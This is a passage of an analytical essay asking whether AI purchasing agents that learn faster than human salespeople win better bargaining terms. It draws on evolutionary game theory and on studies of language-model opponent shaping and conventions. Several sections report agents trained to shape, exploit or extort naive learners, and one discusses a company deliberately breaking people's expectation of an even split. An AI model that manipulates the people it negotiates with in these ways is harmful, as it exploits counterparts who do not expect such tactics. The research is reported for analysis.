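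### Learning-aware agents in 2025 and 2026

More recently, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping with language models. The study trained pairs of agents built on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, in games of 20 rounds. A naive learner updated its parameters after every game. The agent trained to shape it updated only after five games, by which time it had seen the effects of several of the naive learner's updates. After training, the average payoffs per round were as follows.

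| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (zero-sum) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

Chicken is the closest of these to the 4–6 game. Two naive learners ended up in one of its two conventions, and which one varied by run. The shaper quickly stopped swerving and reached the convention it preferred. Even when the opponent initially swerved only about a quarter of the time, the shaper ended with 2.95 and the opponent with 1.05. In a separate test, giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play wasn't enough to produce the effect.

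This is direct evidence that a learning-aware language model can impose a convention on a naive one. But the learning-aware model updated less often than the naive one, so the experiment doesn't show that faster updating wins. Garcia Segura and colleagues also note that they tested only one small model, which chose between two fixed moves and couldn't negotiate in words.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, developed DUOS, an agent whose learning rule was itself learned through training. During play, it uses only its own payoffs and the moves it observes, which is closer to a purchasing agent's position. By the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. DUOS achieved this by changing its behaviour as the opponent learned. When the researchers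 replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds.

Lee and colleagues also ran tournaments between learning methods. SHAPER and M-FOS are earlier methods that learn over many matches how to influence an opponent. The table lists five of the entrants' scores, scaled so that the best in the tournament is 1 and the worst is 0.

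| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| LOLA, with an inferred opponent policy | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Naive learner | 0.15 | 0.87 |

In Chicken, the naive learner outscored all four shaping methods. SHAPER and M-FOS kept going straight, and DUOS, using a rule trained on the prisoner's dilemma, didn't yield to them, so they mostly crashed. Lee and colleagues suggest that SHAPER and M-FOS had learned mainly to exploit because they had trained only against naive learners. This suggests that in bargaining, holding at 6 does well against people who give way and very badly against anyone using the same strategy.

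Fast adaptation can also make an agent easier to exploit. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that could adapt to a new opponent within a single 100-round game. They then froze one agent and trained another against it. The new agent learned to extort the first, inducing it to cooperate on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Weis and colleagues observe that earlier research on shaping often divided agents into naive learners that update frequently and shapers that update slowly. A purchasing agent that adjusts to each salesperson during a conversation could therefore be exploited by a patient salesperson.

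Learning-aware training doesn't have to produce a dominant agent. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning made language models greedy in the prisoner's dilemma and in games of dividing items. The greedy agents could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, when it ran with low thinking effort. The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method practical for large models, unlike LOLA, which needs computation that grows with the square of the number of parameters. The resulting agents cooperated but punished greed, and a naive agent trained against one couldn't exploit it. Unlike in the Nash demand game, players in the item games who together asked for too much still got shares in proportion to their demands.

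### What the faster side must know about people

The faster side can dominate only if it values later orders enough to accept early losses. In the first example, the company is still behind after 13 weeks, so a purchasing manager whose bonus depends on quarterly results might give up too soon.

The company also needs to predict how people will respond. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) offers an approach that may suit people better than LOLA's, because the shaping agent steers its opponent's beliefs and doesn't need to model the opponent's parameters. A company could at least try to estimate what a salesperson expects the next demand to be. However, the opponents in the shaping experiments described here were all algorithms. Testing whether people learn as predictably requires experiments in which people play against learning algorithms.

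A company that overestimates people's willingness to concede could lose a lot of money. If a share *s* of salespeople will never accept 4, a company that holds at 6 can earn at most 6(1 − *s*) per order in the long run. This is less than the 4 it could get by conceding if more than a third of salespeople refuse, and less than the 5 from an even split if more than a sixth do. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of multi-agent systems, and here such a commitment would cost both sides the surplus.

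A fast-learning agent could help the company avoid this mistake by discovering within a few orders which salespeople give way, and then demanding 6 only from them. But salespeople who notice that the agent gives in after a few failures have a reason to hold out until it does. The company gains from fast learning only if salespeople can't use the agent's past concessions to predict when it will give in.

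## The view that speed does not decide the terms

The first two views differ on who gains from learning faster, but both depend on the split still being open when learning starts, and it may not be. People and AI agents might already expect the same split, or the agents' models might be biased towards one convention from the outset. One side might also lose so little by walking away that the other has to accept its terms.

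### Equal division as a shared expectation

People often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out to everyone, which Schelling called a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) give the example of two people who win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100. Any number would work, but people often name 1, 50 or 100.

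In the game with demands of 4, 5 and 6, the even split probably stands out. It is the only stable split in which both sides ask for the same amount, so nobody has to work out which side should get more. People know about splitting evenly from many other settings, and language models learn from human text that often describes it. Both sides would plausibly open with 5, though this is an inference.

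If more than four-fifths of the people and more than four-fifths of the agents already ask for 5, learning speed does not change the terms they settle on. A demand of 4 always succeeds, while a demand of 5 fails only against a demand of 6. Asking for 5 therefore earns more on average than asking for 4 as long as fewer than a fifth of the other side ask for 6. A demand of 6 succeeds only against a demand of 4, and too few ask for 4 to make 6 the better choice. Since 5 is the best demand for everybody, whatever the rest ask for, both groups move towards 5–5, and the faster group gets there sooner.

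*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight models in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Seven models offered between 47 and 51 per cent on average, which is closer to an even split than the 40 per cent that people offer on average across published experiments. Three offered only 20 to 22 per cent, one offered 40 and one offered 60. A company might therefore change its agents' opening terms just by switching models. Each model played against itself, so the offers don't show how it would treat a human salesperson.

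Aharon and colleagues paired models with people in a game called the Bargaining Table. Each disk on a board has a value, and both players separately assign every disk to one player or the other. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Each disk therefore has two stable outcomes, one better for each player, and an obvious way to choose between them is to give the disk to the closer player.

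The people's moves came from an earlier study of university students, so neither side could adapt to the other. Without special prompting, GPT-OSS-120B performed about as well as an agent that always gives a disk to the closer player. The model averaged 28.5 points and the students averaged 32.0. This is fairly good evidence that a shared sense of what stands out can resolve some conflicts of interest without learning. But when the smaller GPT-OSS-20B played, the students averaged only 18.8, while the model again averaged 28.5.

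People and models don't always find the same things salient. On one set of coordination questions, people did clearly better than the models. Aharon and colleagues attribute this partly to answers that depend on culture. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-OSS-120B and often ended with the model picking the first option from a shuffled list. A prompt that asked for the most culturally relevant answer raised the models' coordination to the human level or above. In bargaining, people may also expect something different from a player they know to be an AI.

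### Preferences that models bring with them

A model may also prefer an option that has no special meaning for people, but only in the sense that it produces that option more often than an equivalent one.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game to look for such preferences. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24, all running on the same model. Each agent chose one of ten letters from a list whose order changed every time. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five interactions, and its prompt didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds.

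Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, and the favoured letters differed between models. This happened even when a model's agents showed no clear preference before they had any memory. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only between Q and M, they began with M 51 per cent of the time, which is not statistically different from an even choice. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next in 85 per cent of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, chose Q next in only 45 per cent. The way the agents learned therefore favoured M, although their first choices did not.

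In larger populations, such a bias can determine the outcome. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely four models were to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate larger populations. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The winning word could also depend on the model. Given "her" and "his", populations of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

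Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, reused these probabilities but changed which agents could meet. Agents in the sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long to agree as agents who could all meet one another. But in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network. So a large change in how quickly a population reaches a convention often doesn't affect which one it reaches. None of these experiments made one group learn faster than another, so they don't directly test whether a difference in learning speed matters.

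### Whether the models were repeating what they had read

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) questioned whether the conventions in the original naming-game study had emerged from interaction. They showed 14 models the rules of the game and asked what the rules resembled. Most models identified a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was best. The agents could therefore have been reproducing published findings from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also argued that the simulation made agreement trivial, because after a match its code limited an agent's options to the word that had just succeeded.

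Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. Pairs that stick to their own successful word can even delay agreement across a population, since different pairs start with different words. When the models were asked about the game, their answers also assumed only two players, which suggests that they weren't recalling results about populations. Even knowledge that such games tend to converge would not be enough to work out which letter should win.

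The reply explains which letter the agents settle on more convincingly than why they agree at all. Its most relevant evidence on bargaining is a footnote about informal tests in early 2024, in which most models' responses cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices in the ultimatum game. If that explanation is accurate, an even offer in a well-known experiment may be a poor guide to what a purchasing agent would demand in an ordinary negotiation.

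Bin Tareaf found another reason for caution in a similar naming game. All 24 agents saw the same ten names in the same order, and six of the twelve models reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest the test could detect one. In the five of these models for which Bin Tareaf kept detailed records, both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 interactions.

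When every agent saw the list in its own random order, the same five models needed 75 to 129 interactions. They still settled on the same names as before, so they favoured the names themselves, but the agents now had to adjust to one another first. Qwen2.5-7B, which was also tested, reached a convention in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before. R1-Distill, the only model trained for reasoning, was no slower with shuffled lists, but its convention changed from name A to name E.

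Agents that run on the same model and receive the same prompt might therefore agree on a demand before they have learned anything from people. The naming game can't confirm this inference, because its players don't divide a surplus and both earn the same whichever name wins. An agent that prefers the letter M loses nothing by using it once the others do too. In bargaining, however, an agent that prefers to ask for 5 gets nothing from a salesperson who insists on 6, although it could have earned 4 by asking for 4. The naming game doesn't show how long the agent's preference would last under those conditions.

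### Outside options

A side that loses less when talks fail can afford to ask for more. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem makes this precise. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two sides' shares and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their disagreement points, the solution is to

choose the split that maximises (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Suppose the buyer could gain 2 by ordering elsewhere and the supplier has no alternative. A 6–4 split in the buyer's favour gives (6 − 2) × 4 = 16. The even split gives 3 × 5 = 15, and a 4–6 split gives 2 × 6 = 12. Nash's solution is therefore 6–4, which gives each side 4 more than it would have had without a deal. If neither side had an alternative, the solution would be 5–5.

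This formula has no term for learning, but LaCroix and O'Connor report two results that extend the advantage to groups that learn. Bruner and O'Connor found that a group whose members all have a higher disagreement point is more likely to get the larger share. Young proved that when two populations play the Nash demand game using a memory rule and seldom make mistakes, in the long run they spend almost all their time at Nash's solution.

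A fallback can affect the terms more than speed does. When the only possible demands are 4 and 6, an AI buyer with no fallback does better by asking for 6 only if fewer than a third of suppliers also ask for 6. A fallback of 2 raises that threshold to half. The table shows the share of starting points from which the agents end up with 6 under replicator dynamics. These figures are again arithmetic, not published findings.

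| Learning speed of the AI buyers | Neither side has a fallback | AI buyers have a fallback of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 50% | 63% |
| Three times as fast | 44% | 60% |
| Infinitely fast | 33% | 50% |

A fallback of 2 more than offsets the disadvantage of learning three times as fast, and it gives even infinitely fast agents equal odds.

A fallback changes what is worth asking for, even without threats. LaCroix and O'Connor give the example of a player who remembers the other side demanding 5 once and 6 three times. Without a fallback, asking for 4 would have earned the player 16 over those four meetings, and asking for 5 only 5. If the player gets 4 whenever talks fail, the totals are 16 and 17, so the player asks for 5. In the example, this demand and two chance demands for 6 are enough to reverse a convention that had favoured the other side.

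A few strong bargainers can also help the rest of their group. In simulations with two groups of five, LaCroix and O'Connor raised one player's disagreement point. That player's whole group became more likely to get the larger share, because opponents learned to be careful with that player and then treated the others the same way. Extending this result to AI agents is an inference, but if salespeople generalise across them, one large buyer with good alternatives could likewise improve the terms for smaller buyers' agents.

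An alternative does little for an agent that doesn't act on it, however. In another version of the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points out of 100 for rejecting an offer, so it made sense to reject any offer below 40. Only R1-Distill did this reliably. Two other models became more demanding, but not enough, and two became less demanding. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even one of 10. These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the result may not hold for frontier models. A company would still need to check that its agents turn down orders worth less than the alternative.

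### What speed can still decide

Supporters of the other two views can accept most of this evidence and reply that it rarely leaves only one possible split. With a fallback of 2, Nash's solution favours the buyer, but 5–5 and 4–6 remain stable. In the table above, speed still moves the agents' odds from 63 per cent to 50. Young's result concerns the long run, but a market may stay for a long time at whichever convention it reaches first.

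An expectation of equal division is also less secure once players can tell two groups apart, as in the simulations with dark and light tags. A patient company could try to break the expectation on purpose. As calculated earlier, three failed orders are enough to make a salesperson who remembers ten demands ask for 4 instead of 5.

Models' preferences also don't always determine the convention. When Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that never changed their word, these agents could overturn an established convention if they made up enough of the population, from 2 to 67 per cent depending on the model and the word. Passaro and colleagues found two cases where the pattern of meetings reversed the result. In populations of 100,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run when all agents could meet, and "he" won every run when each agent could meet only four others.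 Neither study varied learning speed.

Learning speed does not affect the terms when only one split is acceptable to both sides. In the earlier example, the supplier could gain 4.5 elsewhere, which rules out only 6–4, so learning speed could still affect whether the two sides settle on 5–5 or 4–6. If the buyer could also gain 4.5 elsewhere, 5–5 would be the only deal both would accept, however fast either learned.

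## How stakes and starting expectations reverse the result

When more than one split is acceptable to both sides, the group that learns faster can end up with either the larger or the smaller share. Groups that respond only to present payoffs move towards whichever demand has the highest payoff against the other side's current behaviour. The faster group gets there first, and the slower group then adapts to that change. In the game with demands of 4 and 6, demanding 4 had the higher payoff when play started from an even mix, so the AI agents moved to it first and people responded by demanding 6. If the tougher demand has the higher payoff at the start, the agents adopt it first and people settle for the smaller share. The first two views could therefore each be right about different markets.

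### Where the direction changes

Bergstrom and Lachmann found that either the faster- or the slower-adapting species can gain the advantage in their two-species game. Veller and colleagues restate the game with a variable payoff, *k*, that each partner receives when both take the milder role. The strategies are relabelled here, and each cell shows the payoff to the individual named on the left.

| | Partner is mild | Partner is tough |
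|---|---|---|
| **Mild** | *k* | 1 |
| **Tough** | 2 | 0 |

Bergstrom and Lachmann showed that the slower species has the larger basin of attraction when *k* is above 1, and the faster species does when *k* is below 1. In the game with generous and selfish partners, *k* was 1.5, so the game favoured the slower species.

The payoffs explain the threshold. Against an even mix of partners, being tough earns 1 on average and being mild earns (*k* + 1)/2, so being mild is better exactly when *k* is above 1. A low *k* means two mild partners do badly together, as when two microbes both make the nutrient that is harder to produce and neither makes the easier one.

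In the bargaining game, a Low demand always succeeds, so it earns the same amount, *L*, against everyone. A High demand, *H*, succeeds only against opponents who ask for Low, which from an even mix means half the time. The fast side therefore softens first if

*L* > *H*/2

If the two demands add up to 10, this means the Low demand is above 3⅓, which is true of demands of 4 and 6 but not of 2 and 8.

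Not every market starts from an even mix. If a share *q* of the other side asks for High, asking for High pays more than asking for Low as long as

*q* < 1 − *L*/*H*

The right-hand side is the balance point. Its position depends heavily on how unequal the two demands are.

| Low and High demands | Balance point | Side with better odds from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 and 5.5 | 18% | Slower |
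| 4 and 6 | 33% | Slower |
| 3 and 7 | 57% | Faster |
| 2 and 8 | 75% | Faster |
| 1 and 9 | 89% | Faster |

An infinitely fast group gets the larger share exactly when the slower group starts below the balance point. If every starting point is equally likely, this happens a third of the time with demands of 4 and 6, and almost nine times in ten with demands of 1 and 9.

The calculation so far assumes that a failed deal is worth nothing to either side. If both sides instead lose *c* when a deal fails, for instance because a production line stands idle, the balance point falls to (*H* − *L*)/(*H* + *c*). With demands of 2 and 8, a loss of 4 lowers it from 75 per cent to 50, and any larger loss gives the slower side the advantage in this model. Good alternatives for both sides raise the balance point, which favours the faster side. With demands of 4 and 6, the faster side has the advantage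 if both sides can get more than 2 elsewhere.

### A worked example with demands of 2 and 8

At the start, half of the AI agents and half of the people ask for 8, and the rest ask for 2. The agents again learn three times as fast, and both groups follow replicator dynamics. Asking for 2 always earns 2, while asking for 8 earns 4 on average at first, so more of both groups begin to ask for 8. The figures in the table come from solving the equations for these payoffs, not from a published study.

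| AI agents demanding 8 | People demanding 8 | Average payoff to an AI agent from demanding 8 | Average payoff to a person from demanding 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 53% | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 55% | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 51% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 38% | 5.0 | 0.1 |

By the time three-quarters of the agents ask for 8, only 55 per cent of people do. From then on, people earn more by asking for 2, so they begin to switch. The agents still earn more by asking for 8, because far fewer than three-quarters of people are asking for 8. In the end, every agent asks for 8 and every person asks for 2.

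The learning is the same as in the example with demands of 4 and 6, but the payoffs have changed, so the people who came out ahead by 2 now come out behind by 6. When every starting point is equally likely, agents that adapt three times as fast as people have about a 59 per cent chance of getting the larger share, and that chance can rise to at most 75 per cent.

As with demands of 4 and 6, different starting demands can reverse the result. If 80 per cent of each group starts by asking for 8, so many deals fail that asking for less works better. The agents lower their demands first, so people get the 8.

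### The same reversal in simulated social groups

O'Connor tested whether the reversal still occurs under the memory rule, with small groups and the demand of 5 included. Her groups differ in size but have no built-in difference in speed. Members of the smaller group meet outsiders more often, so they learn about them faster. In a population split into groups of 18 and 2, each member of the smaller group meets outsiders nine times as often as each member of the larger one. When this faster learning leaves the smaller group with the smaller share, the result is a Cultural Red King effect.

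O'Connor simulated populations of 10, 20 and 100 players who remembered between 2 and 20 opponents. When the Low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5, the smaller, faster-learning group was more likely to end up with less at every setting she tried. When the Low demand was 1 or 2, that group was more likely to end up with more. Adding a 10 per cent chance of error to some of these simulations produced very similar results.

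The threshold of 3⅓ applies when players have only two options, so the result for a Low demand of 3 doesn't contradict it. With a third option, a demand of 7 also fails against players who ask for 5. Against opponents evenly spread over 3, 5 and 7, asking for 3 earns 3 and asking for 7 earns about 2.3. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, asking for 2 earns 2 and asking for 8 earns about 2.7. In the simulations, the result also reverses between these two games.

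The two effects differed in strength. With a Low demand of 4.5 and a very large majority, the larger group got the High share almost every time. The effect could not be this large under replicator dynamics, because the balance point limits how much speed matters. With a Low demand of 2, the advantage of learning fast was much smaller, and the most common outcome was always that both sides asked for 5.

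The payoffs may explain why the even split does so well when the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8. Asking for 5 is better than asking for 2 unless more than 60 per cent of the other side ask for 8. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, asking for 5 is better than asking for 4 only if fewer than 20 per cent ask for 6. Very unequal demands favour the faster side, but they also make it less likely that either side will get the larger share. If people and AI agents can also split evenly, the example with only demands of 2 and 8 probably overstates the risk.

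Real negotiators can usually choose from more than three prices. When O'Connor allowed nine demands, from 10 to 90 per cent of the resource, the smaller group had a slight advantage. She attributes this to higher demands doing better at the start when players have more options. The group that benefits with demands of 4, 5 and 6 can therefore lose its advantage just because bargainers can demand other amounts.

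O'Connor also started the players with empty memories and had them choose their first demands at random. Axtell and his co-authors had instead filled the memories with random demands. Players who best-respond to such memories would start with more High demands when Low is small and more Low demands when it is large, and the faster group would adapt to that initial imbalance. O'Connor's choice matters for applying her results, because people who bargain with AI agents are unlikely to choose their first demands at random.

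### Caution, suspicion and existing norms

O'Connor then added three features that make Low demands more attractive early on. Each strengthened the Red King effect and could turn a Red Queen effect into a Red King effect.

Risk-averse players value a certain small share more than the payoffs alone would suggest. O'Connor represented this with the utility function

*u*(*x*) = 3 ln(*x* + 1)

where *x* is the share received and ln is the natural logarithm. A share of 2 is then worth about 3.3 and a share of 8 about 6.6. Low is now worth exactly half of High, so a game with only these two demands moves from clearly favouring the faster side to the threshold itself. If players can also ask for 5 and the opponents are evenly spread over the three demands, asking for 2 is worth 3.3 and asking for 8 only 2.2. In O'Connor's simulations with these three demands, risk aversion turned the smaller group's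 advantage into a disadvantage. It did the same in the game with nine demands.

O'Connor's two groups were equally risk-averse, but people and AI agents may not be. A company that places thousands of orders can average out its failures, whereas a few failures could make a salesperson miss a monthly target. If only the people are cautious in the game with demands of 2 and 8, the agents still move towards demanding 8 at the start. People now switch to demanding 2 once half of the agents demand 8, rather than three-quarters. By this reasoning, human caution would add to the agents' advantage. The advantage shifts to the slower side only if the faster group is cautious. A developer could make agents cautious by accident, for example by penalising failed negotiations heavily in training.

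O'Connor modelled suspicion of outsiders as a chance that a player would demand High when first meeting someone from the other group. Otherwise, players chose their first demand at random. After that, they best-responded to what they remembered. In a population of 20 with a 90 per cent majority and demands of 3, 5 and 7, the majority's chance of getting the High share rose from 20 per cent without suspicion to about 85 per cent with strong suspicion. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, the minority had the advantage when suspicion was low and lost it when suspicion was high.

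In these simulations, the minority met aggressive outsiders often and learned to ask for less. Majority members had too few such meetings to learn the same lesson before the minority had given way. Both groups were equally suspicious, so the majority's advantage did not come from being more aggressive. With demands of 2, 5 and 8, suspicion makes asking for 2 yield as much on average as asking for 5 when 40 per cent of first demands are High out of suspicion and the rest are random, which makes 60 per cent of first demands High in total.

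Existing norms had a similar effect. At a first meeting, there was some probability that majority members would demand High and minority members Low, as if they had brought the custom from elsewhere. O'Connor's examples include women entering law, a traditionally male profession. With a 90 per cent majority, a stronger norm worsened the minority's disadvantage when Low was 3 and turned the minority's advantage into a disadvantage when Low was 2. A slower minority might have held out until the majority learned to accommodate it.

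The custom in these simulations favoured the slower group by assumption. If the slower group were instead used to giving way, a faster group would quickly learn to ask for High. Some salespeople who deal with AI agents will have spent years conceding to large buyers, while others will have sold scarce goods on their own terms. A fast agent that responds to current payoffs would tend to preserve both customs. This inference from the models suggests that fast learning could help carry old inequalities into markets where AI agents have replaced human buyers.

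### Games with more players or extra rewards

The balance point also depends on the number of players. In Gokhale and Traulsen's version, one generous individual can produce the benefit for the whole group, and all the generous members share the burden of providing it. Going from two players to twenty moves the balance point from one-third of the other species being selfish to about 94 per cent, because somebody else will nearly always provide the benefit. Being selfish is then the better strategy from almost any start, so the faster species becomes selfish first. When one species evolved eight times faster than the other, the faster species had the larger basin of attraction, the reverse of the two-player result.

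Adding even one player can change the result. Gokhale and Traulsen kept a two-player game for one species and changed it to a three-player game for the other. This moved one of the two balance points from 33 per cent selfish to about 56 per cent, enough to weaken or reverse the slower species' advantage. A negotiation might have this structure if several buyers' agents each hope that another will make the concession that saves a joint contract, but separate negotiations between one agent and one salesperson would not.

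Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, modeled a multiplayer game and added a reward for everyone in the group that grows with the number of cooperative individuals. Without the reward, a species that evolved eight times faster had the advantage. Once the reward passed a certain size, the advantage shifted to the slower species, and increasing the reward never shifted it back. This fits the same principle, since a larger reward makes cooperation more attractive at the start and the faster species reaches cooperation first.

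Unequal payoffs and unequal numbers of partners could shift the advantage in either direction, and could produce unequal shares even when both species evolved at the same rate. Gao and colleagues point out that the two species have different balance points in such games, so comparing a single balance point with one-half no longer works. They had to estimate the basins by simulation instead. The warning applies to most real bargaining between companies and individuals, where the two sides rarely have the same alternatives or lose the same amount when talks fail.

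In some models of repeated cooperation, the side that adapts more slowly consistently does better. Frean and Abraham (2003), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, found that a rapidly adapting species becomes highly cooperative while its slowly evolving partner gives little in return. *The Evolution of Extortion* (2012) analyses strategies which ensure that any increase in a player's own payoff exceeds the opponent's by a fixed percentage. When two populations evolve in response to each other, these strategies benefit the slower one, because an opponent facing them still does best by cooperating, and the faster population evolves to do so first.

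### Which expectations people and AI agents bring

The evidence on opening demands is limited. In the ultimatum games described earlier, most of the small models offered about half, but three tried to keep close to 8 out of 10 for themselves. Neither result shows what a purchasing agent will ask of a supplier, or what a salesperson who knows the buyer is an AI will ask in return.

When an agent adapts much faster than people, its unknown opening demands matter less, because it will have adjusted to people's opening demands before they respond to its own. For the game with demands of 2 and 8, the table shows how many people would have to start by demanding 8 for people to get the larger share. The figures again come from the replicator equations.

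| AI agents demanding 8 at the start | Same speed | Agents three times as fast | Agents infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | More than 20% | More than 41% | More than 75% |
| 50% | More than 50% | More than 61% | More than 75% |
| 90% | More than 90% | More than 85% | More than 75% |

At equal speeds, the group with more High demands at the start wins, so a company could gain by programming its agents to open aggressively. The faster the agents learn, the less their opening demands matter and the more people's do. Speed can even hurt the agents. In the last row, 90 per cent of agents and 80 per cent of people start by demanding 8. Agents that learn at people's speed keep the advantage of their larger share, but infinitely fast agents lose it.

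To predict the direction in a particular market, a researcher would therefore need to know what Low and High demands are worth to the agents, what they lose when a deal fails, and what share of people open with a High demand. The values of the demands and the loss from a failed deal determine the agents' balance point. Fast agents should harden if the share of people opening with High is far below that point, and soften if it is far above. Near the balance point, the result also depends on the agents' own opening demands and the exact difference in speed. If many people open with an even split, the researcher would also have to include that demand.

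Without such measurements, the models offer little basis for a prediction. *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution* examines three defences researchers have given for models of the Cultural Red King effect: that their structure resembles the world's, that evidence confirms them, and that they show how something could happen. It argues that none of these strongly supports the models in their present form. The reversals add to that concern for AI agents, because a modeller who chooses demands of 2 and 8 without an even split can reach the opposite conclusion from one who chooses 4 and 6.

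*On the Emergence of Minority Disadvantage* (Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin, 2019) tested the Cultural Red King effect on people who bargained for real money. Participants could demand only 4 or 6. In theory, those stakes favour slow learners, so the experiment could not detect a reversal. A direct test for AI agents would have people bargain with the same learning agent in two games, one with demands of 4 and 6 and the other with demands of 2 and 8. It would record people's first demands and vary only how often the agent updates. If the models are right, and about half of the people open with the High demand in each game, more frequent updates should lower the agent's share in the first game and raise it in the second.

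## Early settlement, the long run and the parts of speed

Several things can make an agent a fast learner, including how often it updates. Bergstrom and Lachmann combined them all into a single multiplier for each species. Veller and colleagues point out that this multiplier has no clear biological meaning, and split speed into four quantities instead. They also follow the two populations long after a convention has formed, and find that the advantage often passes to the other population over that longer period.

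### Four ways to be faster

In their model, each population has a fixed, finite size, and its members play the game with mild and tough roles. At each step, one individual reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member of the same population. An individual with average payoff π reproduces with a probability proportional to

1 + *w*π

where *w* is the strength of selection. Offspring nearly always inherit the parent's strategy, but now and then one mutates to the other strategy. Researchers also use this process to model imitation, in which case a "birth" could be a salesperson dropping their own way of bargaining and copying a colleague's.

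One population can adapt faster than the other because it has a shorter generation time, a higher mutation rate, stronger selection or more members. Population size affects speed because chance matters less in a large population, so useful mutations establish themselves at a higher rate. For bargainers, these four factors would roughly correspond to how often people reconsider their demands, how often they try something new, how strongly they favor demands that have been more successful, and how many of them there are.

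Veller and colleagues changed one quantity at a time and kept the others equal. The table shows which side did better after 50 generations and in the long run, when the starting mix no longer has any influence. *k* is again the payoff to each partner when both are mild.

| What makes one side faster | Small *k*, short run | Small *k*, long run | Large *k*, short run | Large *k*, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
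| Shorter generation time | Faster side | No effect | Slower side | No effect |
| Higher mutation rate | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stronger selection | Faster side | Slower side | Slower side | Faster side |
| Larger population | Faster side | Slower side | Slower side | Faster side |

The short-run results come from computations with *k* at 0.5 and 1.5, and they agree with Bergstrom and Lachmann's. The long-run results come from proofs that apply when mutations are very rare. For selection and population size, the proofs cover only small differences between large enough populations, although computations suggest the results hold more widely. When one side's gain is the other's loss, being faster in any of the four ways helps in the long run.

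### Why the advantage changes sides

Under replicator dynamics, two groups keep a convention once they reach it. In a finite population, a strategy that earns less can still take over by chance, which eventually ends the convention.

Suppose that population 1 is tough and population 2 is mild. They can leave this convention if either population 1 turns mild, which cuts its members' payoff from 2 to *k*, or population 2 turns tough, which cuts its members' payoff from 1 to 0. Payoffs then push the populations into either the old convention or the opposite one.

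When *k* is 1.5, turning mild lowers payoff by 0.5 and turning tough lowers it by 1, so a convention usually ends because the side that was doing well turns mild. This happens more easily in the slower population, where selection is weaker and a loss of 0.5 has less effect on who reproduces. The slower population therefore gives up its good position more often and spends more of the long run in the bad one.

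When *k* is 0.5, a player who turns mild loses 1.5, and one who turns tough still loses 1. A convention now usually ends because the side that was doing badly turns tough. Weak selection also makes this change easier, so the slower population escapes its bad position more often.

The effect can be large. In one set of computations, each population had 50 members and selection was ten times as strong in one as in the other. With *k* at 1.5, the population under weaker selection spent 32 per cent of the long run near the convention it preferred and 64 per cent near the other. With *k* at 0.5, the figures were 68 and 31 per cent. But frequent mutation can reverse the result. When mutations were a hundred times as common and *k* was 1.5, that population spent 46 per cent of the long run near its preferred convention and 35 per cent near the other.

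Even a small difference in selection strength can change a population's success. Veller and colleagues took two populations of 100, both with a selection strength of 0.15, and raised it to 0.16 in one. They measured that population's relative success as the time spent in its preferred convention divided by the time spent in the other convention. This ratio rose by 35 per cent when *k* was 1.5 and fell by 30 per cent when *k* was 0.8.

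Some arithmetic on the first case shows where the 35 per cent comes from. When everyone in the other population is mild, being tough makes an individual fitter than being mild by a factor of

*F* = (1 + 2*w*)/(1 + *kw*)

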